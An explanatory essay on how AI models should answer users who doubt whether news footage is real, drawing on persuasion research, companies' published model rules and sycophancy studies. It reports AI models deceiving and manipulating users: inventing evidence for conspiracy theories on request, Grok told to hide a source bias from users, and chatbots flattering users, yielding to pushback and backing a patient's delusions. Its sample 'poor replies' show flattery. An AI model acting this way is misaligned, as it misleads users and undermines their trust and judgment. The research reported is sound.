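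Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and a better instruction raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The best instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which fits the finding that debunking works through evidence. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

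The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not clearly rise. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts producing inaccurate ones.

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that debunkers can be more accurate without being less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue against people's theories, 11.8% of its claims were false in the version without safeguards, 4.5% in the standard version and 4.0% in the version instructed to be accurate. Belief in the theories fell by about the same amount with all three versions.

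The two sets of results are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models positions on contested political questions, where few facts are decisive. There is plenty of true evidence against the claim that the moon landing was staged, but very little against the claim that footage from last night was fabricated. A developer who rewarded an assistant only for lowering Martin's belief in the claim about the footage should expect it to start inventing evidence.

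### Informing, asking and answering

An assistant that aims to inform gives the user the relevant evidence and doesn't count it as a failure if he still disagrees. In experiments, this approach lowered conspiracy beliefs about as much as open persuasion did. But the informing chatbot was also instructed to give counterarguments, so both chatbots argued against the theory and differed only in their stated purpose. The result is therefore weaker evidence for neutral assistants than it seems. A chatbot that also gave the best evidence for the theory might well lower belief less, but the experiments didn't test one.

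Informing differs from persuading in practice, though critics can object that they are the same because somebody has to choose the facts. An assistant that is informing would report the evidence just as readily if it pointed the other way, and it includes facts that don't fit its conclusion. If Martin's clip is genuine but two others from the same channel were fakes, it mentions the fakes, which a persuader has a motive to leave out.

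Asking questions has a different appeal, because if Martin trusts no broadcaster, his own reasons are among the few things he and the assistant can both work with. The assistant might ask what he would expect to see if the footage were real, or what made him doubt the first clip. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who have to explain a belief sometimes notice gaps in their understanding of it. They also mention that deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, respectful conversations with voters, has produced unusually lasting changes of attitude.

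Good questions also do little damage when the official account is wrong. Someone who suspected a cover-up at Watergate in 1972 could have answered them and ended up with a better case.

There is little evidence, however, that questions alone work. In most of the debunking experiments, all participants described their evidence before first rating their belief, so the baseline already included any doubt this raised. The back-and-forth also seems to matter less than the facts. Questions can be manipulative when they lead to only one possible answer, because the assistant is then making an argument without admitting it. A user who asked whether a clip was real may also reasonably want to be told.

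Answering only what was asked avoids most of these problems and is usually the right choice for Joan. It works badly when the question contains a false assumption. If Martin asks which AI tool produced a clip that a reporter filmed, an assistant that answers directly accepts that a tool produced it. If he asks for proven fakes of the war, an accurate list could still mislead him. Adding a sentence about how much footage reporters have confirmed would help prevent that without turning the reply into a long attempt to persuade him.

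Informing is therefore the best default of the four, and asking questions suits cases where the user's own reasons are the obstacle. Arguing openly is defensible when the user asks for it ("try to convince me"), because the user has then consented and the assistant only has to be accurate.

### What OpenAI has published

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, with a section headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The model was to inform people without trying to influence them, and to present the facts even when a user rejected them. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI used the heading "Seek the truth together" for its guidance on helping users think without steering them towards an agenda.

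OpenAI changed the Spec again on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

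The main rule on sycophancy is to approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it guesses they would like it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sums this up as taking a side when asked and otherwise staying objective. So the model may give Martin the strongest case that the footage is generated if he asks for it, but should not do so merely because he sounds suspicious.

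That distinction could be hard to maintain, because the same update adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. After months of Martin's suspicions, the model has to use this history to understand his questions but not to decide what answer would please him.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage in the new Spec that comes closest to a ruling on persuasion. In it, OpenAI rejects both a model that optimises for immediate approval, which is not much use, and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may raise considerations the person has overlooked and "help the user reflect", but it may not treat its prediction of their eventual view as the view they hold now. In Martin's case, this allows the model to offer evidence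 and ask questions, but not to try to persuade him on the grounds that he would thank it later.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. Martin would be a difficult case, though OpenAI has addressed parts of it. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", which covers Martin's question about the AI tool. They also record guidance from October 2025 that when users express ungrounded beliefs, models should acknowledge their feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas".

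These defaults are subject to a firmer limit. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz found this part unchanged a year later. A developer could build a debunking product that hides its aim, as the early experiments did, only if accurate but undisclosed persuasion does not count as manipulation.

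### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgment than on ranked rules. Its standard of honesty is stricter than most people's, since Claude should not tell even white lies. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which mostly rules out flattery. On contested political questions, Claude should be balanced and wary of promoting its own opinions, but where the evidence is clear, it should plainly say what the evidence shows, even to people who don't want to hear it.

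Two other parts of the constitution matter for Martin. Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, so it can't dismiss a suspicion just because an authority has denied it. Claude should also influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Anthropic suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. An undisclosed debunking campaign would probably fail that test.

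Assistants may not follow their published rules. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it complied in 97% of conversations. That is hard to reconcile with a document under which Claude should almost never deceive the people it talks to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly did not comply, but OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

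In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. It did so after Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. In the published instructions, xAI described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

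In early July 2025 xAI added an instruction for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, with a note that it did not need to repeat this to the user. The company also added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI deleted the posts, removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims and apologised.

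xAI's explanation was that a separate change had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, including one to mirror the tone of the posts Grok was answering, so it would be too simple to blame the line about the media. That line also applied to opinions, not to reports of what happened. It is still a poor rule for a user like Martin, because an assistant that discounts the media in advance starts from something like his assumptions and will find it hard to notice when a broadcaster is right. Because of the note, he wouldn't know that the line had shaped the answer.

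Grok also showed unusually clearly why people worry about company influence. That same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and had looked for its maker's. This kind of influence can reach users even if nobody planned it. xAI then instructed the model to reach its own conclusions.

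### Where the rules leave Martin

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all say they value truth-seeking. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't want their models to flatter, manipulate or withhold clear facts to avoid conflict, and both allow a one-sided case when a user asks for one. The sharpest disagreement is over sources. Anthropic wants its models' confidence to match the evidence, whoever supplies it, while xAI instructed its model in 2025 to trust one kind of source less before seeing any evidence.

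The rules do not specify how long an assistant should keep trying to change a user's mind. Suppose Martin has read the satellite evidence and rejected it. Repeating it may be badgering, but dropping the subject may look like agreement, especially if he then asks for help with a post about the "fake war". Letting the matter rest would respect his judgment, though honesty favours stating clearly at least once that the assistant still thinks he is wrong. The published principles support both respect and honesty, but give no guidance on how to weigh them on the tenth exchange.

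Being objective is also difficult with someone who rejects every source. For most questions, it means giving a fair account of what reliable sources report. Martin disputes which sources are reliable, so an answer that seems objective to Joan will seem partisan to him.

### Why believe a text generator at all

Martin could reasonably ask why he should believe a program that produces plausible text. It hasn't seen the war, a company with its own interests built it, and it has called fakes real before. He also can't judge its reliability by how convincing it feels. Costello and colleagues found that people came to trust AI more even after a chatbot without safeguards had argued for their conspiracy theory. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade.

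Martin can check some of what an assistant tells him without trusting it. If it points out that a clip was online two years before the battle it supposedly shows, he can look for the earlier copy himself. He can also judge an argument by its steps, no matter who wrote it. But he can't check everything, and the assistant still chooses what to show him.

When Martin has to take the assistant's word, how much he should trust it depends on what besides the evidence might have led the assistant to its answer. Suppose an assistant that follows the evidence judges 80% of clips correctly, real and fake alike, and Martin starts out 90% sure that a clip is fake. The table compares this assistant with two others. Half the time, one ignores the evidence and agrees with Martin. The other ignores the evidence equally often, but defends the official account that the clip is real.

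| Assistant | Martin's belief after the answer "fake" | Martin's belief after the answer "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 97% | 69% |
| Agrees with him half the time | 93% | 69% |
| Defends the official account half the time | 97% | 86% |

When an assistant tends to flatter users, its agreement is weaker evidence, but its disagreement is still strong evidence because a flatterer would not disagree without a reason. An assistant that sets out to defend the official account weakens the one answer that could have corrected Martin. If it tells him the clip is real, he can say it would have told him that anyway. This is a practical argument against active debunking, separate from the ethical ones, because an assistant known to have a side is less useful as evidence to the people it most wants to reach.

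Martin can't see which of the three he is using, but he can test it. He could ask about clips whose origin he already knows, ask in a new conversation without revealing his opinion, or ask a rival company's model, though the models may have been trained on much the same text. He should also apply his objection evenly. If the assistant's answers are worthless because it generates text, so was its answer last week that a clip was fake.

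Leah can't use these tests in the same way if she thinks the known clips and the rival model are part of the same deception. The assistant can't help by vouching for itself either. A deceptive assistant would give the same assurance, so the assurance gives her no evidence either way.

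## How to put the reply together

An assistant can follow the eight steps in the table to inform users like Joan and Martin. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence in an experiment, and some steps have much more support than others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Find out what the user doubts, and why | Experiments show that answering a person's own reasons works. That an assistant should ask for them is an inference. |
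| 2. Grant the part that is true | Mostly inference, with some support from simulated conversations |
| 3. Separate the single item from the general claim | Inference |
| 4. Check the item, or admit that no check is possible | Tests of chatbots' accuracy |
| 5. Give the most relevant evidence | Experiments. The preference for evidence that users can test themselves is an inference. |
| 6. State confidence and what is unknown | Mostly inference |
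| 7. Ask what would count against the belief | One experiment with a serious weakness |
| 8. Hold the position under repetition, and change it for new evidence | Simulated conversations show how often chatbots give in. The benefit to users is an inference. |

Joan usually needs only a check of her clip and a clear answer. Martin may need every step, spread over several messages.

### Understanding the doubt

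When Martin writes that all the footage is AI, he could mean every clip of the war or every clip in his feed. He may believe this because a helmet looked odd in one clip, or because he has distrusted broadcasters for years. The assistant needs to know what he means and why he believes it before it can address his reasons. Participants in the debunking experiments wrote down their reasons first, but an ordinary user may not have done so.

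A model can also misread a belief that someone has spelled out. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues excluded 88 of the roughly 1,000 people still eligible because they said the model's summary of their belief was inaccurate. Restating the doubt in a few words lets the user correct a misreading. This step goes wrong when the assistant asks too many questions. Someone who sends a clip and asks if it's real has given enough information for a search, so the assistant should include whatever it has found with any question.

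The assistant should then say specifically which part of the doubt is true. For example, it could say that AI-generated clips of this war have circulated, which is a claim Martin can check. A vague concession is more likely to mislead him. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies ways that chatbots can distort users' beliefs, gives the example of a chatbot that is asked whether 5G towers caused COVID by weakening the immune system. It replies that "there's been a lot of debate" and never mentions the scientific consensus. Praising Martin's vigilance could also mislead him.

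Developers who try to remove flattery from a chatbot can make it cold. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in 500 scenarios. In each scenario, another model played a user who sent five messages and adapted to the replies. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the chatbot acknowledged, without exaggeration, what the user had shared. For example, if a user believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it, a good reply says that the earth is round and also responds to the humiliation.

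Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic but worse at acknowledging users. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% of the relevant scenarios to 7.4%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge users rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. An instruction that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut its sycophancy failure rate to 24.9%, with almost no failures to acknowledge users. The researchers had tuned that instruction on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

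Acknowledging the user probably won't make the facts more persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told their chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them, it put much less effort into building rapport, yet belief fell about as much. The assistant should still grant what Martin gets right, because ignoring it would be inaccurate and rude.

### Separating the clip from the claim

Martin can't learn much about the rest of the footage from a single clip. If it's fake, he has only found one more fake. If it's genuine, it disproves the claim that all the footage is fake, but he can still reasonably claim that nearly all of it is.

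He learns more from a random sample. If at least half of the footage were fake, five clips chosen at random would all be genuine at most about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). This only works if he and the assistant agree on how to choose the clips before seeing them, and if someone can establish whether each one is real. Clips that nobody can verify either way may be fake more often than the others, so leaving them out could make the footage look more reliable than it is.

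The assistant can also separate the two questions too eagerly. If a user has asked only about one clip, an assistant that lectures them about footage in general is answering a claim they never made.

### Checking the item

A chatbot can check recent news much better if it can search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in February 2026. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. On the questions about American and Canadian news, turning off the search tool lowered the chatbots' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

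The models did much worse when the question contained a subtle mistake. One question asked who the survivors of an avalanche were, and one of the possible answers was the BBC's description of the dead. Four models that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of these right. GPT-5, the weakest, accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The models are no longer current and the researchers used only 100 such questions, but an assistant could easily make the same error with Martin. If he asks which AI tool made a clip, it may search for AI tools without first checking whether AI made the clip.

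Detection software is less reliable for video that has passed through social media. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested detectors on 1,830 real crisis videos and 16,056 generated ones, and no type of detector worked consistently across video generators. After simulated sharing on social media, the proportion of fakes caught by specially trained models fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. If a clip has been through several apps, a result of "no AI found" is therefore almost no evidence that it wasn't AI-generated.

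When the assistant can't check something, it should say so and explain what is missing, such as the original file or a second recording. It must never imply that it ran a search or a detector when it only looked at the picture.

### Giving evidence and stating confidence

The assistant should start with the evidence that most directly addresses the user's reason for doubt. For someone as distrustful as Martin, it should prefer evidence he can test himself, though no experiment has compared such evidence with well-sourced facts.

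*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to show users how to check something. In the study, 67 people judged real and fake news items, each a headline with a picture, in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised their accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on new items, which they judged alone straight afterwards, fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last.

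Participants did better on fakes before getting help if their chatbot tended to ask guiding questions, and worse if it tended to give the answer at the start. These correlations come from a small sample, and the researchers looked at many conversational strategies, so some may be due to chance. While people were still talking to the chatbot, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, if anything. A sensible compromise is to give the answer and then one check the user could repeat on the next clip.

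The assistant should also say how sure it is, and why. But a chatbot's "95% sure" may mean little unless someone has tested how often it is right when it gives that figure. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on 198 images and recorded a confidence rating for each answer. The best models were more accurate than the young adults, but their confidence was no better matched to their accuracy than the young adults' was.

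Specific words usually convey uncertainty better than invented percentages. If the assistant says "I found no second recording, so I can't confirm this clip," Martin learns what is missing, which he wouldn't learn from a general warning about fakes.

### Asking what would change the user's mind

Asking Martin what would count against his belief can show whether any evidence could change his mind, and what the assistant should look for. In the experiment after the attempt to kill Donald Trump, a chatbot asked one participant, "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?"

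The most direct test of such questions comes from Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. Street epistemology means talking to people about how they came to believe something, without arguing against it. The participants were Americans who agreed with a conspiracy theory, rating it at least 6 out of 10. One group discussed their reasons and doubts with a chatbot that offered no facts of its own, another wrote down their reasons, and a third wrote down their reservations. Belief fell slightly in all three groups, by amounts that did not clearly differ.

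The experiment had no control group that only gave the two ratings. Since the researchers had selected people with high ratings, some of the fall would have happened anyway. When people wrote down their reservations about ordinary food claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, their belief in those claims fell by about as much. That could be the same statistical effect, or reflection could weaken true beliefs as well as false ones. The researchers found no significant change among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies.

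So the question is more useful for finding out what Martin would accept than for changing his mind. It can also sound like a trap. The assistant can make it fairer by saying what would change its own answer, such as an earlier copy of the clip with an AI label.

### Holding a position

When the user objects, the assistant should ask what has changed since its last answer. A new document or recording may justify a different answer, but repeating the same claim more forcefully doesn't. Giving in under pressure was the most common type of sycophancy that Pulipaka and colleagues found, occurring in a third of the relevant scenarios on average. Of the sycophantic failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. No model in these scenarios refused to update when the user supplied good evidence.

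The assistant can hold its position without pasting the same paragraph again. After the second repetition, it can state its conclusion in a sentence, say what evidence would make it reconsider, and let the user move on.

### Joan and the politician's clip

Suppose Joan sends her clip, filmed in a shop, and writes, "Is this real? He tells pensioners to stop complaining, but his hand looks smeared and everyone in the comments says it's AI." The assistant searches and finds the shop's photographs of the visit and a local newspaper's full recording. In the recording, the politician reads out a rival's remark and then criticises it.

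A poor reply would agree with Joan: "Good eye! Smeared hands are a classic sign of AI, and you're not the only one who noticed. This is very likely a deepfake." This treats a weak clue as proof, and Joan will probably use the same clue to reject other genuine clips.

A poor, dismissive reply would be: "This video is authentic. Be careful with comment sections, which often spread misinformation." The first sentence is correct, but Joan now believes that he insulted pensioners. The reply also ignores the hand and gives her no way to check.

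A better reply would be: "The recording seems real, but someone has cut it in a misleading way. The local paper's full video shows the same moment about four minutes in, where he reads out what a rival said and then disagrees with it. The shop's photos show the same jacket and shelves. The smeared hand isn't much evidence either way, because compression often does that to moving hands. I only have the copy you sent, so I can't rule out small edits, but you can play the two videos side by side." This reply starts with the answer, covers both whether the clip is real and whether it is misleading, and doesn't ask a question because the assistant doesn't need to.

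Joan might reply, "But hundreds of people say it's AI." The assistant could write, "Most of them are pointing at the same hand, so that's still one clue. If anyone has found a difference between this clip and the paper's video, send it to me and I'll look." This would be more helpful than giving in and saying the clip "may well have been altered", or dismissively telling her that popularity isn't evidence. If Joan then sends a comparison in which his words differ between the two videos, the assistant has new evidence and should reconsider its answer.

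### Martin and the war footage

Martin sends a clip of a soldier on a damaged street. "All the footage from this war is AI," he writes. "Look at his helmet, it changes shape." This time the assistant finds no earlier copy, no news report and no second recording of the scene.

An agreeable reply might be: "You're asking the right questions. There are AI videos of this war everywhere, and most people would miss a detail like that helmet. It makes sense that you've stopped trusting what you're shown." The reply doesn't include the claim that all the footage is fake, but Martin will hardly notice the omission.

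A dismissive reply might be: "The idea that all war footage is AI-generated is a conspiracy theory. Reputable news organisations have verified many videos of the conflict. Please rely on trusted sources." In the audit by FitzGerald and colleagues, chatbots commonly opened by labelling the idea a conspiracy theory. Doing so doesn't explain the helmet, and the appeal to trusted sources relies on trust that Martin lacks. The reply also seems to vouch for a clip that nobody has checked.

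A better reply would be: "People have posted a lot of AI-generated clips of this war. X says it found one man running 31 accounts that posted them. I can't tell whether your clip is AI-generated, because I found no earlier copy and no other recording of the scene. The helmet could be a sign of AI, but compression can also make moving edges change shape. You can test that by filming someone walking past in a cap and sending the video through the same app. Even if this clip is fake, that doesn't mean the others are. Several videos show the same destroyed market from different streets, and they match a satellite picture. Do you mean every clip of the war, or most of the ones you see?"

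"Every clip," Martin answers. "The satellite companies are in on it, and you're part of it too."

An agreeable assistant might reply, "I understand why you'd feel that way, and you could be right that I've been trained to hide things," but it would be inventing support for his accusation. A dismissive one might reply, "I'm an AI, so I have no reason to deceive you," but that is no reassurance when a company built and controls the assistant.

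It would be better to stop asking him for trust and say, "I can't prove that from inside this chat. A company built me, and AI assistants have been wrong about clips before, so my word isn't enough. The test with the cap doesn't depend on me or on a satellite company. If you know anyone who lives there, you could ask them what they've seen. You could also look for footage that one side admits is real even though it embarrasses them. What would a genuine clip have to show for you to believe it?"

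This kind of admission is useful because an army would normally prefer to call damaging footage fake. It is weaker evidence if Martin thinks both armies are staging the war together, but he would then have to defend the claim that there is a much larger plot.

If he answers that he would believe an event filmed by two strangers from different angles, the assistant can look for such recordings. He and the assistant can agree on a rule for picking five events, so that neither chooses only the convenient ones. If he answers that nothing would persuade him, the assistant can point out that a perfect helmet wouldn't have reassured him either, so the helmet can't be his real reason, and ask what his real reason is.

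The user may insist, "You know it's all fake. Just admit it." The assistant can answer, "I don't think it is, and nothing new has come up since my last message. I still can't confirm your clip. If you find an earlier copy, I'll look again." If he finds one that its maker labeled as generated, the assistant should immediately say that he was right about that clip, but his claim about all the other footage would need its own evidence.

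Nobody has tested this way of responding to a user who says "you are part of it too". The debunking experiments changed the minds of people with little trust in AI, but distrusting a chatbot is different from believing it is part of the plot.

### Hard cases

Sometimes the user is right. If Joan's clip is a deepfake, the assistant should say so in its first sentence, without a preamble about misinformation. It should still correct her reasoning if she was right for the wrong reason. For example, if the proof is the uploader's own label and not the smeared hand, the assistant should tell her, so that she doesn't judge other clips by their hands. A user can also be right about a whole category, such as videos from an account that posts only generated clips. The assistant should then agree about the account instead of saying only that "some of its content may be inaccurate".

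An assistant has little evidence about an event that is only hours old. Suzgun and colleagues found high scores on questions about articles the BBC had already published, so their results don't cover the period before any reporter has confirmed anything. Scores also fell by about 16 or 17 points when the chatbots had to write an answer instead of choosing one. The chatbots got 79% right in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other regions, partly because they relied on English sources that gave different details. An assistant asked about a strike in a small town should therefore search in the local language as well.

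The assistant should also say when it searched, list what reporters have confirmed, and say what might settle the rest. In the Trump experiment, the chatbot that Costello and colleagues used distinguished "the absence of complete transparency" from "the presence of a deliberate cover-up". The distinction is useful in the first hours after an event, when officials may be silent because they don't know either. An assistant that can't search should say it has no information about the event rather than deny that it happened.

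If the assistant was wrong earlier, it should identify the false statement and give the evidence against it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) suggests that such corrections can work, since rebutting a chatbot's false claims more than undid the belief they had created. However, the researchers had planned the correction and delivered it within minutes. If an assistant corrects itself a week later, the user may already have repeated the false claim to others.

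The correction should also cover what the user inferred from the mistake. If the assistant wrongly told Martin that a broadcaster's clip was AI-generated, it should add that the broadcaster was right. Otherwise he may accept that the clip was genuine but keep the extra distrust the error caused.

A long conversation that has drifted is harder to repair, because the assistant's own earlier agreement affects its next reply. It can return to the original question, set out the evidence again as if for a new reader, and compare the result with what it has been telling the user. If they differ, it should say which of its messages went too far. A sudden, unexplained change of tone could make Martin think the company had stepped in to silence the assistant. Starting a new conversation might help too, but only if the assistant doesn't carry over his opinions from its memory of earlier chats. This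 advice is mostly inference.

### How to test such an assistant

A test has to measure whether users get better at telling real from fake, not just whether they become less suspicious. Researchers could recruit people like Joan and people like Martin, and show each of them 20 genuine and 20 generated clips of similar events. Participants would say whether each clip was real and how sure they were. They would also rate their agreement with a general statement, such as "most footage of this war is AI-generated", and their trust in several sources.

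The researchers would then assign them at random to an assistant that follows the eight steps, an ordinary assistant, or a chat about something unrelated. Afterwards, and again a month later, everyone would judge new clips without help. The table shows three possible results for someone who starts out fairly suspicious.

| | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Correct overall | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
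| Before the conversation | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Afterwards, more trusting of everything | 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Afterwards, more suspicious of everything | 85% | 70% | 57.5% | 0.51 |
| Afterwards, better at telling them apart | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 |

If the researchers counted only the real clips that people wrongly rejected, the second and fourth rows would look equally successful. The rating of the general statement is a separate measure, because Martin could get better at judging individual clips and still believe that most of the footage is fake. Each person judges only 20 fakes, so one person's score could easily be off by 10 points or more, and the researchers would need hundreds of people in each group.

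The study by Rani and colleagues comes closest to this design. People judged real and fake items on their own, then with a chatbot, and then judged new items on their own. Over the four weeks, their accuracy on fakes fell while their accuracy on real items held steady, so discernment fell. But everyone used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain the fall. The researchers had also removed six of the 55 items because their system misjudged them, so the study provides little evidence about what people do when the assistant is wrong.

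The assistant needs its own test, in which simulated users bring both real and fake items, push back without evidence, and sometimes supply good evidence. Parts of this already exist. The collection of crisis videos includes 633 generated clips that fooled all five human reviewers, which would make good hard cases. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) has 600 AI-generated images that imitate notices, receipts, screenshots and similar documents, along with 450 real images to measure false alarms. But it treats every AI-generated image as untrustworthy, so it doesn't test whether a chatbot can separate how an image was made from whether its message is true.

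For the pushback, *FIGS* offers ten-message conversations and the benchmark by Tang and colleagues offers longer ones. Both adapt to the chatbot's replies, which makes the pressure harder to resist than a fixed script. Kirgis and colleagues graded every reply for eight behaviours, including pushback, escalation and sycophancy. Conversations with nearly the same total score could develop very differently, so a test for drift should report scores turn by turn. The two human graders in that study agreed only moderately, so a new test would need clearer definitions.

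Researchers should run the final test in the app that people use, and repeat it after every major update. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) argues in its title against relying on tests run through the developer channel, and the audit by Kirgis and colleagues supports this.

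## When the belief may be a sign of illness

Leah thinks that someone generates the news for her and that the people around her are actors. She may be ill, or she may be repeating something she read or describing a strange feeling in dramatic words. An assistant can't diagnose her from a chat, but it still has to answer, and the reply that suits Martin could make things worse for her.

### How clinicians recognise a delusion

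Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses contact with reality and may also hallucinate or think in a disorganised way. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. By that definition alone, Martin might count as delusional too. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that such definitions make it hard to tell delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking.

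Clinicians therefore also ask whom the belief is about and who shares it. *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?* (Veling, Sizoo and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on conspiracy theorists and people with paranoid delusions. People with a paranoid delusion almost always think they are the plot's only target, and usually no one else shares their belief. Their beliefs also come more from unusual experiences of themselves, reality or other people than conspiracy theorists' beliefs do. Leah thinks the deception is meant for her, whereas Martin thinks the public is being deceived, and he can find plenty of people online who agree.

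Distress and loss of function matter as well. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to give more weight to these, and to how firmly and constantly someone holds a belief, than to how plausible it sounds. Plausibility has become a poor guide because phones do track people and apps do tailor posts to each user. A clinician who doesn't know this could mistake an accurate observation for a delusion.

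One person can hold both kinds of belief. Harry, a 33-year-old patient in *Finding order within the disorder*, believed that the earth was flat and NASA was hiding it, as many people without a psychotic illness do. He also believed that a camera in his room had filmed him picking his nose, that the whole world was talking about the video, and that strangers scratched their noses in the street to show him they had seen it. An assistant that only debunked the flat earth claim would have missed these possible signs of illness.

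Some philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line between conspiracy beliefs and delusions. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that neither conspiracy beliefs nor delusions on a single theme generally come from a disorder in how people form beliefs. Even if that is right, Leah may be frightened and not sleeping, and an assistant can respond to that without deciding which kind of belief she has.

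### Conditions that resemble Leah's belief

The closest match to this belief is the delusion that Joel Gold and Ian Gold described in *The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012). Their patients believed that someone was filming their daily lives and broadcasting the footage as entertainment. The name comes from a 1998 film about a man whose whole town is a television set full of actors. Gold and Gold argued that particular delusions change with the culture while the broad types stay the same. In 1810, for example, a doctor described a patient who thought that a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him.

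Delusions now commonly involve technology. Bokhari and colleagues cite an American treatment programme in which 104 of 201 patients with delusions had ones involving technology. The odds of a patient having such delusions rose by about 15% a year between 2016 and 2024. Even a router resetting could set off a patient's fears.

In misidentification delusions, people are mistaken about who someone is. A person with Capgras syndrome believes an identical impostor has replaced somebody they know, and a person with Frégoli syndrome believes a stranger is somebody they know in disguise. *Capgras and Fregoli delusions* (Viseu, Tavares and Barbosa Pinto, 2022) describes a 34-year-old man with both. He thought that his mother was an impostor and his doctor was a childhood friend in disguise, and that they meant to harm him. He came to the emergency department after becoming verbally aggressive towards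 his mother, so the safety of the supposed impostor can matter too.

Derealisation can sound similar but is a different condition, in which the surroundings seem unreal, dreamlike or artificial but the person knows that this is a feeling. *A case presented with “as if” phenomenon* (Ghosh, Tamuli and Dihingia, 2007) explains that someone with it isn't convinced that the world has changed, and that brief episodes are extremely common. The lasting disorder affects about 1% of people, according to *A case series of 223 patients with depersonalization-derealization syndrome*, but in one German insurer's records for 2006 only 0.007% had the diagnosis. A user who writes that "everything looks like a film set" may therefore have derealisation without having heard of it. The assistant can ask whether it feels as if people are acting or whether the user believes that they are.

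### What is known about chatbots and delusions

Most early accounts of delusions linked to chatbots came from the press. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a review by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues of 17 such cases. The people in these cases often believed that they had discovered the true nature of reality, that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that they had a romantic bond with it.

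Doctors' reports give the order of events, which the press cases often lack. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a man of 19 who saw coded messages in online media and avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. His parents reported only later, when treatment had brought limited improvement, that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) report that a chatbot backed a manic patient's delusions and contradicted medical advice. They considered the chatbot one factor but not the main cause.

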